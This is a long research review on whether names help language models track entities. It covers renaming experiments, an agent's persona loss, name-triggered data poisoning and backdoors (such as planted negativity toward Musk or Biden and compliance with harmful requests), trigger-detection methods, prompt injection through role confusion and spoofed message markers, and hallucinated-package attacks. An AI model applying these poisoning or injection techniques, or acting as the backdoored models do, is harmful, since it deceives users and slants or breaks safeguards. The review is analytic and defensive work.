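Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning*, gave Flan-T5-XL and GPT-J five worked examples followed by a question. In a typical problem, Alice has a ball and goes to the kitchen, and the model must say where the ball is. They replaced the main character's name in the examples, the question or both, using a list of 4,250 first names. The answer should be the same for Alice and Eve, but accuracy changed by −2.7 to +8.0 percentage points depending on the name.

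The upper figure overstates how much a well-chosen name helps. On that task, even the worst name raised accuracy by 2.6 points, perhaps because using one name throughout made the examples more alike. The 8.0-point gain also came from a majority vote among the ten best names, and voting can improve accuracy by itself. The researchers could not explain why some names worked better. Accuracy did not correlate with a name's frequency, its length in tokens, or its effect on how predictable the prompt was.

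*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) tested much newer models on a benchmark built from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*, in which courtiers insult each other in polite language. Models have to work out what a speaker really means, what a listener concludes, or whether a remark is sincere. For 508 multiple-choice questions, the researchers consistently replaced the characters' names, aliases and any titles containing names, but kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue. They did this twice, with different pseudonyms each time.

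| Model | Original names | Pseudonyms, set A | Pseudonyms, set B | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.22% | 32.09% | 32.87% | −3.74 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on the benchmark | 63.39% | 64.17% | 63.98% | +0.69 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.50% | 52.36% | 52.95% | −3.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81% | 56.69% | 59.84% | −3.54 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 67.91% | 58.07% | 58.27% | −9.74 |

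The most likely explanation for the losses is that the models had learned about the drama in training and the names helped them recall it, though Kang and colleagues don't know how much of it the models had seen. The drop for Qwen3.8 Max is large and almost identical for both sets of pseudonyms. The smaller losses are fewer than 20 questions each, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro the difference between the two sets is almost as large as the average loss. The specially trained model held steady even though it had learned from scenes with the same cast under their original names, which suggests that its training taught it to rely on the dialogue.

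Both studies compare one name with another. Alice still has a name after being renamed Eve, and so does a consort given a pseudonym. The experiments therefore measure how much a model benefits from familiar names, but cannot show whether having a name helps at all.

### How much familiarity is worth

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of familiarity on a larger scale. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. For each text, they made ten versions with invented people, places and companies, and different numbers and dates. They kept the order of events and made sure totals still added up.

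All nine models did worse on the invented versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. Some of the drop may be due to the new numbers rather than the new names. The models were not simply reciting what they had learned about the real topic, because when they got a reasoning question about an invented version wrong, they gave the real article's answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time.

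The researchers also replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share replaced rose towards half, then partly recovered as the articles became entirely fictional. This fits the idea that facts in the text compete with facts in the model's weights, since the weights contain no facts about an invented company.

Familiarity therefore seems to add a few points when the text contains everything needed to answer. But the invented companies still had names, so this benchmark has the same limitation as the renaming experiments.

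### Taking the name away

In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) had models play fictional characters from a written profile, and replaced each character's name with a placeholder that meant "anonymous character". On one benchmark, which scores answers from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's average for staying in character fell from 2.88 to 2.79. The changes for Gemini 2.0 Flash (3.25 to 3.23) and Llama 3.1 405B (2.91 to 2.91) were not statistically significant.

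A placeholder is a poor substitute for a description because it works much like an invented name, with the same unusual string appearing wherever the character does. The other characters also kept their names, so a model asked to play someone whose friends are Ron and Hermione can probably infer which character it is playing.

Other studies compare names with descriptions for different purposes. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) asked four models to answer as a person identified by either a name like "Darnell Pierre" or a label like "Black person". For Black men and women, the name often brought the answers closer to those of people in the group. This reflects what the models learned to associate with the name and the label in training, and does not show how long the effect of either lasts.

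*IRC-Bench* (2026) tested search programs on people's reminiscences about things they never name. Each program had to find the right one among 12,337 candidates. A program trained for the task ranked the right candidate first 35.4% of the time when the index held descriptions, and 30.0% when it held only names. This is unsurprising because the reminiscences consist of descriptive clues, but it shows that a name is not always the better way to find something. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), which tried to keep knowledge of particular things out of a model by removing names from its training text, acknowledges that descriptions can also identify things on their own.

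An older paper, *Are Large Language Models Robust Coreference Resolvers?* (2023), found that InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, had more trouble linking descriptions than names to earlier mentions. This seems to favour names, but the examples came from ordinary documents, where names and descriptions differ in many other ways. For instance, writers tend to repeat a name word for word, while "a company" may be called "the firm" later.

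### Recall of things without names

If descriptions faded quickly, models should have trouble recalling unnamed things. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with texts from experiments on human readers. In one text, a mechanic kicks a metal chair, and about 15 sentences later the text mentions "the metal furniture" he kicked.

In another set of 16 texts, an unnamed thing was mentioned either about 6 or about 15 sentences before a later reference to it, and the title sometimes drew attention to it. For four of the five models, the later reference was least surprising when the gap was short and the title drew attention to the thing, and most surprising when neither was true. Yet Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B answered questions about the thing almost perfectly. A model of modest size can evidently keep track of something unnamed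 over 15 sentences, so testing whether models keep track of named things for longer requires much larger gaps.

A description can also put a model into a state that resembles the one a name produces. When Cárdenas Piepereit compared small models' states after a description with their states at 11 candidate nouns, the right noun usually ranked at or near the top for similarity. In the best layer, the average of 1 divided by its rank was 0.73 to 0.91, where 1 would mean always first and chance is 0.27. The match was not always exact, since in deeper layers of Phi-3 mini, transplanting states from a description of a similar object often raised the probability of the right noun almost as much as transplanting states from the correct description. The experiment measured the states straight after the description, so it doesn't show how long they last.

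### The agent that stopped being Paul

A model can also stop treating a name as its own while the name remains in the text. In February 2026, a user sent a greeting on the chat service Discord to their personal agent, Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent replied as though Paul were someone else and denied that it could message the user there. Its software had previously been sending it automatic "heartbeat" messages, which prompt an agent to check for tasks.

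In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) ruled out an initial suspicion that the repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona. Nothing went wrong in 46 tests with Paul's persona in the system prompt (the developer's instructions that accompany a conversation), even in an exact replay of the incident.

The software caused this by including the persona when a session started but leaving it out of every later turn. In one logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 to 27,478 characters between the first turn and the second, while the conversation history stayed intact. The model could therefore still read everything it had written as Paul.

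Fraile Navarro then varied whether the software supplied the persona on every turn or only on the first. Each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the greeting. A session failed if the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise that the user was talking to it, or included the code word meant for answering heartbeats.

| Situation | Persona in the system prompt | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
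| Heartbeats, then the greeting | Every turn | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| Heartbeats, then the greeting | First turn only | 37 of 40 failed |
| A conversation about Paul's life and work, then the greeting | First turn only | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
| Heartbeats, then a greeting without the name "Paul" | First turn only | 0 of 10 treated Paul as someone else, but all 10 said they were Claude when asked |
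| Normal conversation resumes after the user's correction, then "who am I talking to right now?" | First turn only | 1 of 18 answered as Paul |
| The same question | Every turn | 17 of 17 answered as Paul |

A single heartbeat made all ten sessions in that condition fail, and more heartbeats did not make failure more likely. Restoring the persona for the greeting prevented the problem in all 20 sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

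The figures of 1 of 18 and 17 of 17 depend on a scoring method that Fraile Navarro revised after coders disagreed about replies that mentioned both Paul and Claude. The original method gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the conclusion is the same. It is less clear why a conversation preserved the persona when a heartbeat did not, because the conversation both involved a person and contained far more about Paul. The study covers only one model and one kind of agent software.

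Fraile Navarro distinguishes an identity that the model represents from one that it enacts. The model represents Paul if it can use information about him, for example to say who he is. It enacts Paul if "I" in its replies means Paul. In terms of discourse referents, the entry for Paul was still accessible, but "I" now referred to a different entry.

An experiment in *Slot Machines* fits this distinction. Qwen3 32B encoded the user's and the assistant's descriptions of themselves in the same way as descriptions of fictional characters. If that is typical, the entry alone does not identify which character is speaking, so the model has to get that from something else, such as the system prompt.

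Paul's name and history were not enough to keep the persona stable. The name made the failure more visible, because the agent took a message addressed to Paul as meant for someone else. But every session used a named persona, so the study cannot show whether a name makes a persona more stable. That would require comparing "Paul" with an equally detailed persona that has no name.

### An experiment that would settle it

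A direct test would use texts that introduce several people, say where each one lives, and much later ask for the home of one of them. Only the words that introduce this target person would change. No description can be both as rare as an invented name and as common as a familiar one, so the test needs two descriptions:

| | Rare in training texts | Common in training texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Torvel Quask | Claire Morgan |
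| Description | a left-handed falconer | a retired teacher |

Comparing the two rows shows the effect of naming, and comparing the columns shows the effect of familiarity. The phrases would need the same number of tokens, and each text should contain only one Claire and one teacher. "Claire Morgan" is familiar as a name but should not be associated with any particular person. A separate condition with famous names could measure the effect of stored facts.

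*What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) uses part of this design for models that process speech. It pairs sentences with copies that contain either different real names or generic phrases such as "the man". "The man" would be too vague for a test of recall, because a failure might just mean that the model could not tell which man the question was about.

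The question should come in two versions. One would repeat the words that introduced the person, as in "Where does Claire Morgan live?" or "Where does the retired teacher live?" The other would use a clue that is the same in every text, such as "Where does the person with the green umbrella live?" If names have an advantage over descriptions only in the first version, that advantage must depend on the question's wording, which helps the model search the text for a match. An advantage in the second version would suggest that introducing someone by name makes them easier to find however the question refers to them.

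The gap could range from 100 to 100,000 tokens. The text in between should mention other people, since filler with nothing worth tracking makes the task too easy. The number of people should vary separately from the length, because Drożdż and Heilbron found that human readers lose track as a story becomes more complex, but not simply as it becomes longer. At each distance d, the measure would be:

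score(d) = log P(right city) − log P(most likely wrong city)

lead(d) = score(d) with the name − score(d) with the description

Experiments on human readers suggest that a name could make someone easier to find without making their entry last longer. The table separates these two possibilities.

| Result | Interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| All four versions do equally well | Neither naming nor familiarity helps |
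| Common names and common descriptions lead equally | Familiarity helps, but naming does not |
| Both names lead by the same amount at every distance | Names are easier to find but do not last longer |
| Both names lead by more as the gap grows | Names last longer |

If the model answers the question about the umbrella better for Claire than for the teacher, activation patching could then locate the cause. The experimenter would run the text about the teacher, but replace the vectors of the passage that introduces her with those from the passage that introduces Claire. The vectors for the text between the introduction and the question would stay as they were, because letting them change would simply recreate the version with Claire. The model would recompute only the question and the answer. If the score rose to Claire's level, the model must be finding her original entry more easily when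 it processes the question. If the score did not change, the name must have helped by leaving traces in the text in between.

The experimenter would also have to confirm that the model uses the introductory passages. *Slot Machines* provides a method. It swapped the traits of two characters, so that Carol was tall instead of Alice, and transplanted the vectors from both characters' sentences into the model's run on the original text. This made the model more likely to answer Carol when it had to name the tall character. Doing the same with two people's cities, at each distance, would show whether the original entries still determine the answer.

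On present evidence, a rare name seems unlikely to work much better than an equally rare description when the question repeats the original wording. *Mixing Mechanisms* describes a search by word that needs only a matching word, and a repeated description should supply one as well as a name does. The result for the umbrella question is harder to predict.

Any difference may also be small. If the model is right about 90% of the time, measuring a difference in accuracy to within one percentage point takes roughly 7,000 independent texts per condition. Matched pairs of texts would reduce that number. The questions could be given to the strongest current models, but the patching would require open models.

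## Can an attacker attach a behaviour to a name during training?

An attacker who can change the model itself does not need it to keep track of a name through a long text. Data poisoning, which means slipping examples into a model's training data, can leave a behaviour in the weights, where it affects every later conversation. Models already recall stored facts about famous people when their names appear, so a name might trigger a planted attitude in the same way.

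### A string, a person or a class

If an attacker trains a model to be negative about Joe Biden, the model could link the negativity to the string "Joe Biden", to the man himself, or to a class he belongs to, such as American presidents. Some questions can distinguish these possibilities, but ordinary questions containing his name cannot.

| Question about | Linked to the string | Linked to the person | Linked to the class |
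| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joe Biden, by name | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| "The president who took office in 2021" | Normal | Negative | Negative |
| A plumber who is also called Joe Biden | Negative | Normal | Normal |
| Barack Obama | Normal | Normal | Negative |

Early work on poisoning used strings as triggers. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used the phrase "James Bond" and trained models to treat texts containing it as positive. With 100 mislabelled examples in the training data, a model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase, in tasks it had not seen in training. With 100 correctly labelled examples instead, it misjudged 55.6%.

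The phrase did not have to be a name, and even the insult "this talentless actor" worked well. The researchers made their test texts by replacing other names with the trigger phrase, so the exact string was always present. Their results show that a model can learn to react to a string, but not whether it can learn to react to a person.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used a topic as the trigger in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. They poisoned 1% of the 52,000 training examples for Alpaca 7B, a small model built on LLaMA, with slanted answers to questions about one topic. The model then answered every question on that topic as if it came with a hidden instruction to be negative or positive.

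| Topic | Negative answers, before and after negative poisoning | Positive answers, before and after positive poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joe Biden | 0.0% → 44.5% | 82.5% → 93.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% → 72.0% | 82.0% → 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% → 32.0% | 35.5% → 73.0% |

The negativity spread little to related names. Poisoning the model against Biden raised the rate of negative answers about Kamala Harris by only 1.5 percentage points and about Donald Trump by 0.5. The largest increase was 5.3 points, for DeepMind when the target was its rival OpenAI. The model had therefore not linked the behaviour to a whole class of entities. But the questions were all in English, and the researchers did not separately test questions that avoided the target's usual name, so a link to the string would explain the results as well as a link to the person or company.

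### Elon Musk in ToxScreen

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) come closer to an entity trigger in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 poisoned models to see whether a defender could find what they had planted. Most of the models react to a code word, phrase or writing style, but the entity-steering models are meant to turn negative whenever the conversation is about Elon Musk.

The researchers specified Musk by his full name, short forms such as "Elon", descriptions such as "the Tesla CEO" and "the SpaceX founder", and a list of facts. They had Claude write varied questions about him with negative answers, and similar questions about other subjects with neutral answers. After training, they asked 60 new questions that named Musk, and a second Claude model judged whether each answer was negative about him. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack on each model.

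| Model | Answers negative about Musk |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% |

For questions that did not mention Musk, the rates were 0% to 3%. The judge counted only negativity towards Musk, so a model that had become hostile to every entrepreneur would also have scored close to zero. The low rates therefore don't show that the attack was precisely targeted. The comparison also leaves out how negative an unpoisoned model would have been about Musk on the same 60 questions.

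Hughes and colleagues describe this attack as having no lexical trigger, since nobody adds a code word to the question. But the model may still have learned to react to the words "Elon" and "Musk". All 60 test questions named Musk, so a model that had learned only this would have done just as well. The researchers did not report separate results for descriptions such as "the Tesla CEO".

In one of their sample answers, a poisoned model responded to a question about gigafactories and Tesla's reliance on them by attacking the company's unnamed owner for "his erratic management style". The question did not name Musk, so the model apparently linked Tesla to him. But "Tesla" probably also appeared often in the poisoned examples, so it could have become a trigger word itself.

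### From Biden to Trump and Obama

Another group of ToxScreen models learned to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a phrase for Biden, such as "President Biden" or "POTUS Joe". Some of these models also complied when the prompt contained "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. However, "Joe" and "Biden" had each appeared in the training phrases, so the models may have been responding to the separate words rather than to a reference to Biden.

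Phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, up to 97% of the time. Shared words probably don't explain this. The model seems to have learned a trigger based on meaning, but one closer to "prominent American politician" than to Biden. The 97% figure needs some caution, because in one test of the same behaviour in a poisoned Llama 3.1 8B, the median candidate other than the trigger succeeded 53% of the time.

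The trigger spread here, but Yan and colleagues saw almost no spread from Biden to Trump. This may be because their slanted answers were about Biden, so the content of the answers tied the behaviour to him. In ToxScreen, the phrase was added to an unrelated request and the matching harmless examples had no such phrase, so the training didn't require the model to distinguish Biden from Trump. If this is right, how far a behaviour spreads depends more on the contrasts in the training data than on whether the trigger is a name.

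### Could a defender find the target?

Hughes and colleagues tried several ways of finding the trigger. They assumed that the defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

The simplest method worked best. It inserts about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they set off the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Methods that construct a trigger from the model's gradients never found the planted one. They produced strings that broke the model's safeguards whether or not it had a backdoor.

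A further test helps to separate planted triggers from such strings. It measures how strongly the input and the model's parameters jointly affect the behaviour, a quantity the researchers call coupling:

suppression ratio = coupling with the candidate in the prompt / coupling without it

A low ratio suggests that the candidate lets the model bypass its usual mechanism, as expected of a backdoor. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most false alarms and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The researchers' description of the method gives a different cutoff, 0.70, so it is unclear how well a cutoff fixed in advance would work on a new model.

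These results overstate how well a defender would do, particularly against entity steering. The planted trigger was always on the list of candidates, and the judge scored negativity towards the person the attacker had targeted. A defender who knows to check for negativity towards Musk has already solved most of the problem. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who does not suspect the target cannot detect the attack. Asking the model about thousands of public figures might help, but the defender would need to know how negative a normal model is about each one.

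Models with planted negativity scored up to about 10 percentage points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But the researchers measured this difference against clean versions of the same models, which the defender in their scenario does not have. For general negative sentiment, removing half of the attention heads or feed-forward layers reduced the attack's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but it also reduced accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 58% to about 44%. The behaviour was evidently not confined to a few parts that a defender could safely remove.

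### A topic compared with a code word

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) assume a more powerful attacker, who trains the model and then distributes it. Some of their models turn negative whenever a question is about the target topic. Others do so only if the question also contains code words, such as "truck" or "btw", so the target's name can appear both in questions that trigger the negativity and in questions that don't.

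They had GPT-5 nano rate the answers from 0 (not negative) to 1 (extremely negative). Unpoisoned Llama 2 7B scored 0.13. The table averages their results over all attack methods and amounts of poisoned data.

| Topic | Topic and code words | Topic alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joe Biden | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| OpenAI | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Abortion | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The topic alone had a higher average than code words, but most of that lead comes from one method, introduced by Yan and colleagues. Without that method, the average for the topic alone falls to 0.24, compared with 0.21 for code words. The method trained the model on answers from GPT-4, whereas the others used answers from Llama 2 itself, so the lead may reflect better training examples rather than a better kind of trigger.

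Planting positive attitudes hardly worked with either kind of trigger. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, only slightly below the model's starting score. One defence against the planted bias, retraining the model so that its internal states change more smoothly from layer to layer, left some negative bias in place and damaged general performance. Another defence, checking the model's output against a second, trusted model, worked better but required running two models at once.

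### Would a topic without a name do as well?

Abortion is a topic rather than a named entity, and in both studies it was the hardest of the three to make models negative about. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because models see far more discussion of abortion than of OpenAI in their original training, which makes their attitude to it harder to change. The same explanation would apply to a name that models had seen discussed as often.

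Other results also count against a general advantage for names. When Yan and colleagues planted positive attitudes toward abortion, Biden and OpenAI, the share of positive answers rose most for abortion, by 37.5 percentage points, because answers about Biden and OpenAI were already mostly positive. As a share of the possible increase, the gain was 58% for abortion, 60% for Biden and 83% for OpenAI.

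Das and colleagues repeated this attack in two forms. When the training answers were simply negative, the average score was 0.23 for abortion, 0.42 for Biden and 0.49 for OpenAI. When each training answer combined an ordinary response with a negative one, all three scored about 0.49, so abortion, the only topic that is not a name, no longer scored lower. The researchers do not explain why.

Names do not seem easier to plant in a model's answers either. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, trained 22 models to mention a target whenever the question ended with a fixed sentence. Averaged over the models, the share of answers mentioning the target rose by 35 percentage points for immigration, 34 for Starbucks, 31 for Trump and 16 for Tesla. Results differed much more between models than between targets. They also depended on the trigger, with success for Tesla in Llama 3 8B ranging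 from about 5% to 97%.

"Abortion" and "immigration" are still single, distinctive words, so they share one of the main advantages of a name. None of these studies tried the stricter test of using a target that people can only describe, such as left-handed teachers who live in port towns.

### Statements about a chatbot called Pangolin

All these attacks show the model examples of the behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether describing the behaviour is enough. They trained models on statements about seven fictional chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", without including any of Pangolin's answers. They then gave the models an English question and asked how Pangolin would reply.

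The largest version of GPT-3 did the right task 17% of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots, up from about 2% before this training. It succeeded only when the training data included many different wordings of each description. When a single sentence was repeated 300 times instead, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, which the researchers attribute to noise in the scoring.

They also tested whether a model would produce the behaviour when the question described the chatbot instead of naming it. Some training texts said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answered in German, but none mentioned both Latent and German. When the question mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", the best model, LLaMA 13B, did the right task 9% of the time. The earlier percentage was for GPT-3, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the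 behaviour transferred only weakly from the chatbot's name to a description of it.

A behaviour associated with one name can also spread to other names. In another experiment, the researchers took a model that had learned about Pangolin and rewarded it for positive film reviews, with a much larger reward for answering in German. The model soon answered in German 88% of the time. Afterwards, it tended to do so even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

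These models are very old by current standards, and accuracy rose with size in both families tested. Today's models may be much better at acting on what they have learned about a name and at connecting that name to a description.

### A person whom the data never name

Training on descriptions alone can also lead a model to adopt a famous person's persona. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary of 2025 experiments by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model on 90 details that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and did not identify him, but the model took on Hitler's persona and began to behave badly in many other ways.

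Betley and colleagues also describe "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. They trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals in the second film of the series. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the character's murderous goals from the first film. The connection between the year and those goals had to come from what the model had learned earlier about the films.

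Fu and colleagues found a simpler kind of generalisation. They trained models to be unhelpful when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and to behave normally for 2022 and 2023. Llama 3 8B scored about 63 for helpfulness in the normal years and 27 in the trigger years. It scored only 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, which had not appeared in the training data. The trigger was therefore something like "2024 or later", rather than just the strings "2024" and "2025".

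The Hitler experiment shows that a name is not always necessary if the model can combine the clues. This presumably works only for people the model already knows a lot about. The experiment also changes whom the model speaks as, whereas the attack on Musk changes what the model says about someone else. A model that takes on a persona from scattered facts might not apply a dislike planted on a person's name when the person is only described.

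Someone checking the training data by searching for "Hitler" would find nothing. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an attacker plants a favourable attitude, for example towards the United Kingdom, in data that seems intended only to teach a model to be concise. Such poisoning can survive attempts to clean the data.

### Aliases and other languages

None of these poisoning experiments shows whether a planted attitude persists when the person is named in another language or by an alias that was missing from the poisoned data. If the attitude depends on one of the neurons that Yona and colleagues found for famous entities, it should carry over to misspellings and some translations of the name. But an unfamiliar nickname might not trigger the behaviour, because the models in Sakata and colleagues' work had trouble with very different names for the same thing.

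*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests whether a poisoned model prefers a statement that favours one entity over the same statement with a rival's name swapped in. Only the names differ, so the comparison isolates their effect.

To test whether the behaviour is linked to the person rather than the string, researchers could poison a model using only one form of a name, then replace that form in the test statements with a nickname, a description or a translation. The translation should use a different script, because a German question about Joe Biden still contains the string "Joe Biden", while a Chinese or Arabic one might not. Researchers should also ask about an unrelated person with the same name, since a behaviour linked to the string would appear there too.

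The researchers should first check that the poisoned model knows whom each form refers to. Without that check, a normal answer about "the president who took office in 2021" might only mean that the model failed to identify Biden. They should also compare the model's answers for each form with those of an unpoisoned model.

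## Do attacks inside a prompt work through names or through mistaken speakers?

Poisoning requires access to a model's training data or parameters. Most attackers can only put text where a model will read it, such as on a web page that a software agent opens while working for a user. If the page contains a command and the agent obeys it, that is a prompt injection. The command may name a company or a file, but on one view the names are incidental, and the attack works because the model mistakes the page's words for the user's.

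### Who the model takes to be speaking

A transformer receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. The software labels each part with a role: the developer's system prompt, the user's messages, the model's private reasoning, its replies, or the output of tools such as a web browser. Developers train models to follow the user's instructions and to treat tool output only as information.

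In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models' internal states match these labels. They took ordinary web text, labelled each passage with each of the five roles in turn, and trained linear probes to predict the role from the model's vectors. Because the text was the same for every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the label.

The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. For the passages in which the model had reasoned about its answer, the probes gave an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning. The average was still 83% after the researchers removed all the labels, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's. The wording alone was enough for the probes to classify the text as reasoning, even when the label was false. Similarly, when the researchers relabelled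 users' messages as tool output in four open models, the probes still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the messages came from the user.

Ye and colleagues added text that imitated a model's own reasoning to harmful requests. This worked about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models that almost always refused the plain requests. When another model rephrased the added text, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, so the models do not seem to have assessed the argument.

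### From confusion to obedience

Ye and colleagues grouped 626 of these attempts by how strongly the probes classified the added text as the model's own reasoning. The success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest readings to 90% in the group with the highest. But the attempts include both original and rephrased texts. The originals had higher readings and succeeded far more often, so the trend would look strong even if the probes could not predict which originals would work.

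A second experiment avoids much of this problem. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send a private file to an outsider, keeping the command the same and changing only the text around it. Success rose from 2% to 70% as the probes assigned a higher probability to the command coming from the user. This relation held even among attempts in which the surrounding text made the same claim about where the command came from.

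This experiment is the strongest evidence that names are incidental. Any names in the command stayed the same, so they cannot explain why some attempts worked and others failed. Names could still have an effect, since the experiment never varied them. It also changed the text rather than the model's internal state, so the surrounding words might have made the agent more compliant in some other way.

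### Wording and message boundaries

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, October 2026) studies attacks in which a tool's output impersonates the user. It distinguishes two cues a model could use to work out who sent a message: content, meaning the message's style and subject, and structure, meaning the markers that show where each message starts and who sent it. Genuine markers are special tokens that cannot occur inside a message, so an attacker can only imitate them in ordinary text. A model could therefore get every role right by finding the latest genuine marker and reading the role next to it.

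Attacks that used both cues succeeded more than 95% of the time on five of six models in a simple test with tools, and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On tasks from AgentDojo, an established benchmark for prompt injection, Claude Opus 5 carried out malicious tasks in 28.6% of cases when the real user asked for them and 29.7% when the attacker did. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. These models still refused many tasks, but whether the request came from the user or the attacker made almost no difference to how often they complied.

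The AgentDojo test favored the attacker because the software passed on the injected text without altering any characters. With the benchmark's default formatting, the attack worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. It worked on both models with another common format.

Edelman and colleagues then separated the two cues by asking models whether a phrase came from a tool. Some conversations had misleading content without imitation markers, and others had imitation markers around random web text. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost always answered correctly when the conversation had misleading content, but not when it contained imitation markers. Which cue has more effect seems to depend on how the question is worded, so these results may not describe fixed traits of the models.

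### What adversarial training fixes

A small transformer that Edelman and colleagues designed by hand shows how a model could combine the two cues. It gives each message a score, which is positive for the user and negative for a tool:

role score = (1 − w) × evidence from content + w × role label

The evidence from content is the average of log(P(word | user) / P(word | tool)) over nearby words. The role label is +1 for the user and −1 for a tool. Another setting, η, controls how much weight the model gives a label that follows an imitation marker, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same as a genuine label).

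In ordinary conversations, the content and the label agree, so the model can get the role right with a low or high w. If training includes tool output that sounds like a user, only a high w gives the right answer. But if the training data contain no imitation markers, η has no effect on the score, so training does not push it down. The model can therefore learn to ignore misleading content and still treat a fake marker as real.

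The researchers saw this when they trained small transformers from scratch. At first, misleading content fooled the networks but imitation markers did not. After the networks were trained on misleading content, only imitation markers fooled them. The researchers then gave Qwen3.5 27B extra training against one kind of attack at a time. The table shows how often each version correctly identified the sender when tested on attacks that were not in its training.

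| Test | No extra training | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training worked very well against the attacks it targeted. A developer could presumably combine the two, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist all the attacks they tried. But they worry that a model trained this way may still not have learned the reliable rule, and could fail on an attack not included in its training.

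### Comparing the model's belief with the truth

The software that runs a model always has a record of each message's true source, so it can detect an impersonation by checking whether the model's internal state matches that source. Edelman and colleagues trained linear probes for this check on conversations of random tokens that contained no attacks. In tests on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, the probes could catch more than 99% of attacks with no false alarms. The researchers counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, since the others do no harm.

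Asking the model who sent each passage also caught every attack, until the researchers added an instruction about how to answer such questions. Asking then caught 0% of attacks for Gemma and 25% for Qwen, while the probes still caught all of them.

The probes detect only text that the model attributes to the wrong speaker. They would miss a web page that states a falsehood without impersonating anyone, and a made-up name can do harm through such a falsehood.

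### Packages that do not exist

Programmers install packages of reusable code by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these names and upload malicious code under it, and anyone who follows the model's advice will then install that code. The attack works through the name, because the installer fetches whatever the registry holds under that exact string, and it does not involve mistaking one speaker for another.

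Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, used newer models to repeat a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues. The original study covered 16 models and 576,000 code samples. Invented names made up 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models. Spracklen and colleagues also reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find many of the recurring names in advance by asking the model ordinary programming questions.

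Churilov used the same prompts in April 2026 on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates, mainly because they counted some correct code as errors. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Just over half of the 104 were one edit away from the name of a real package.

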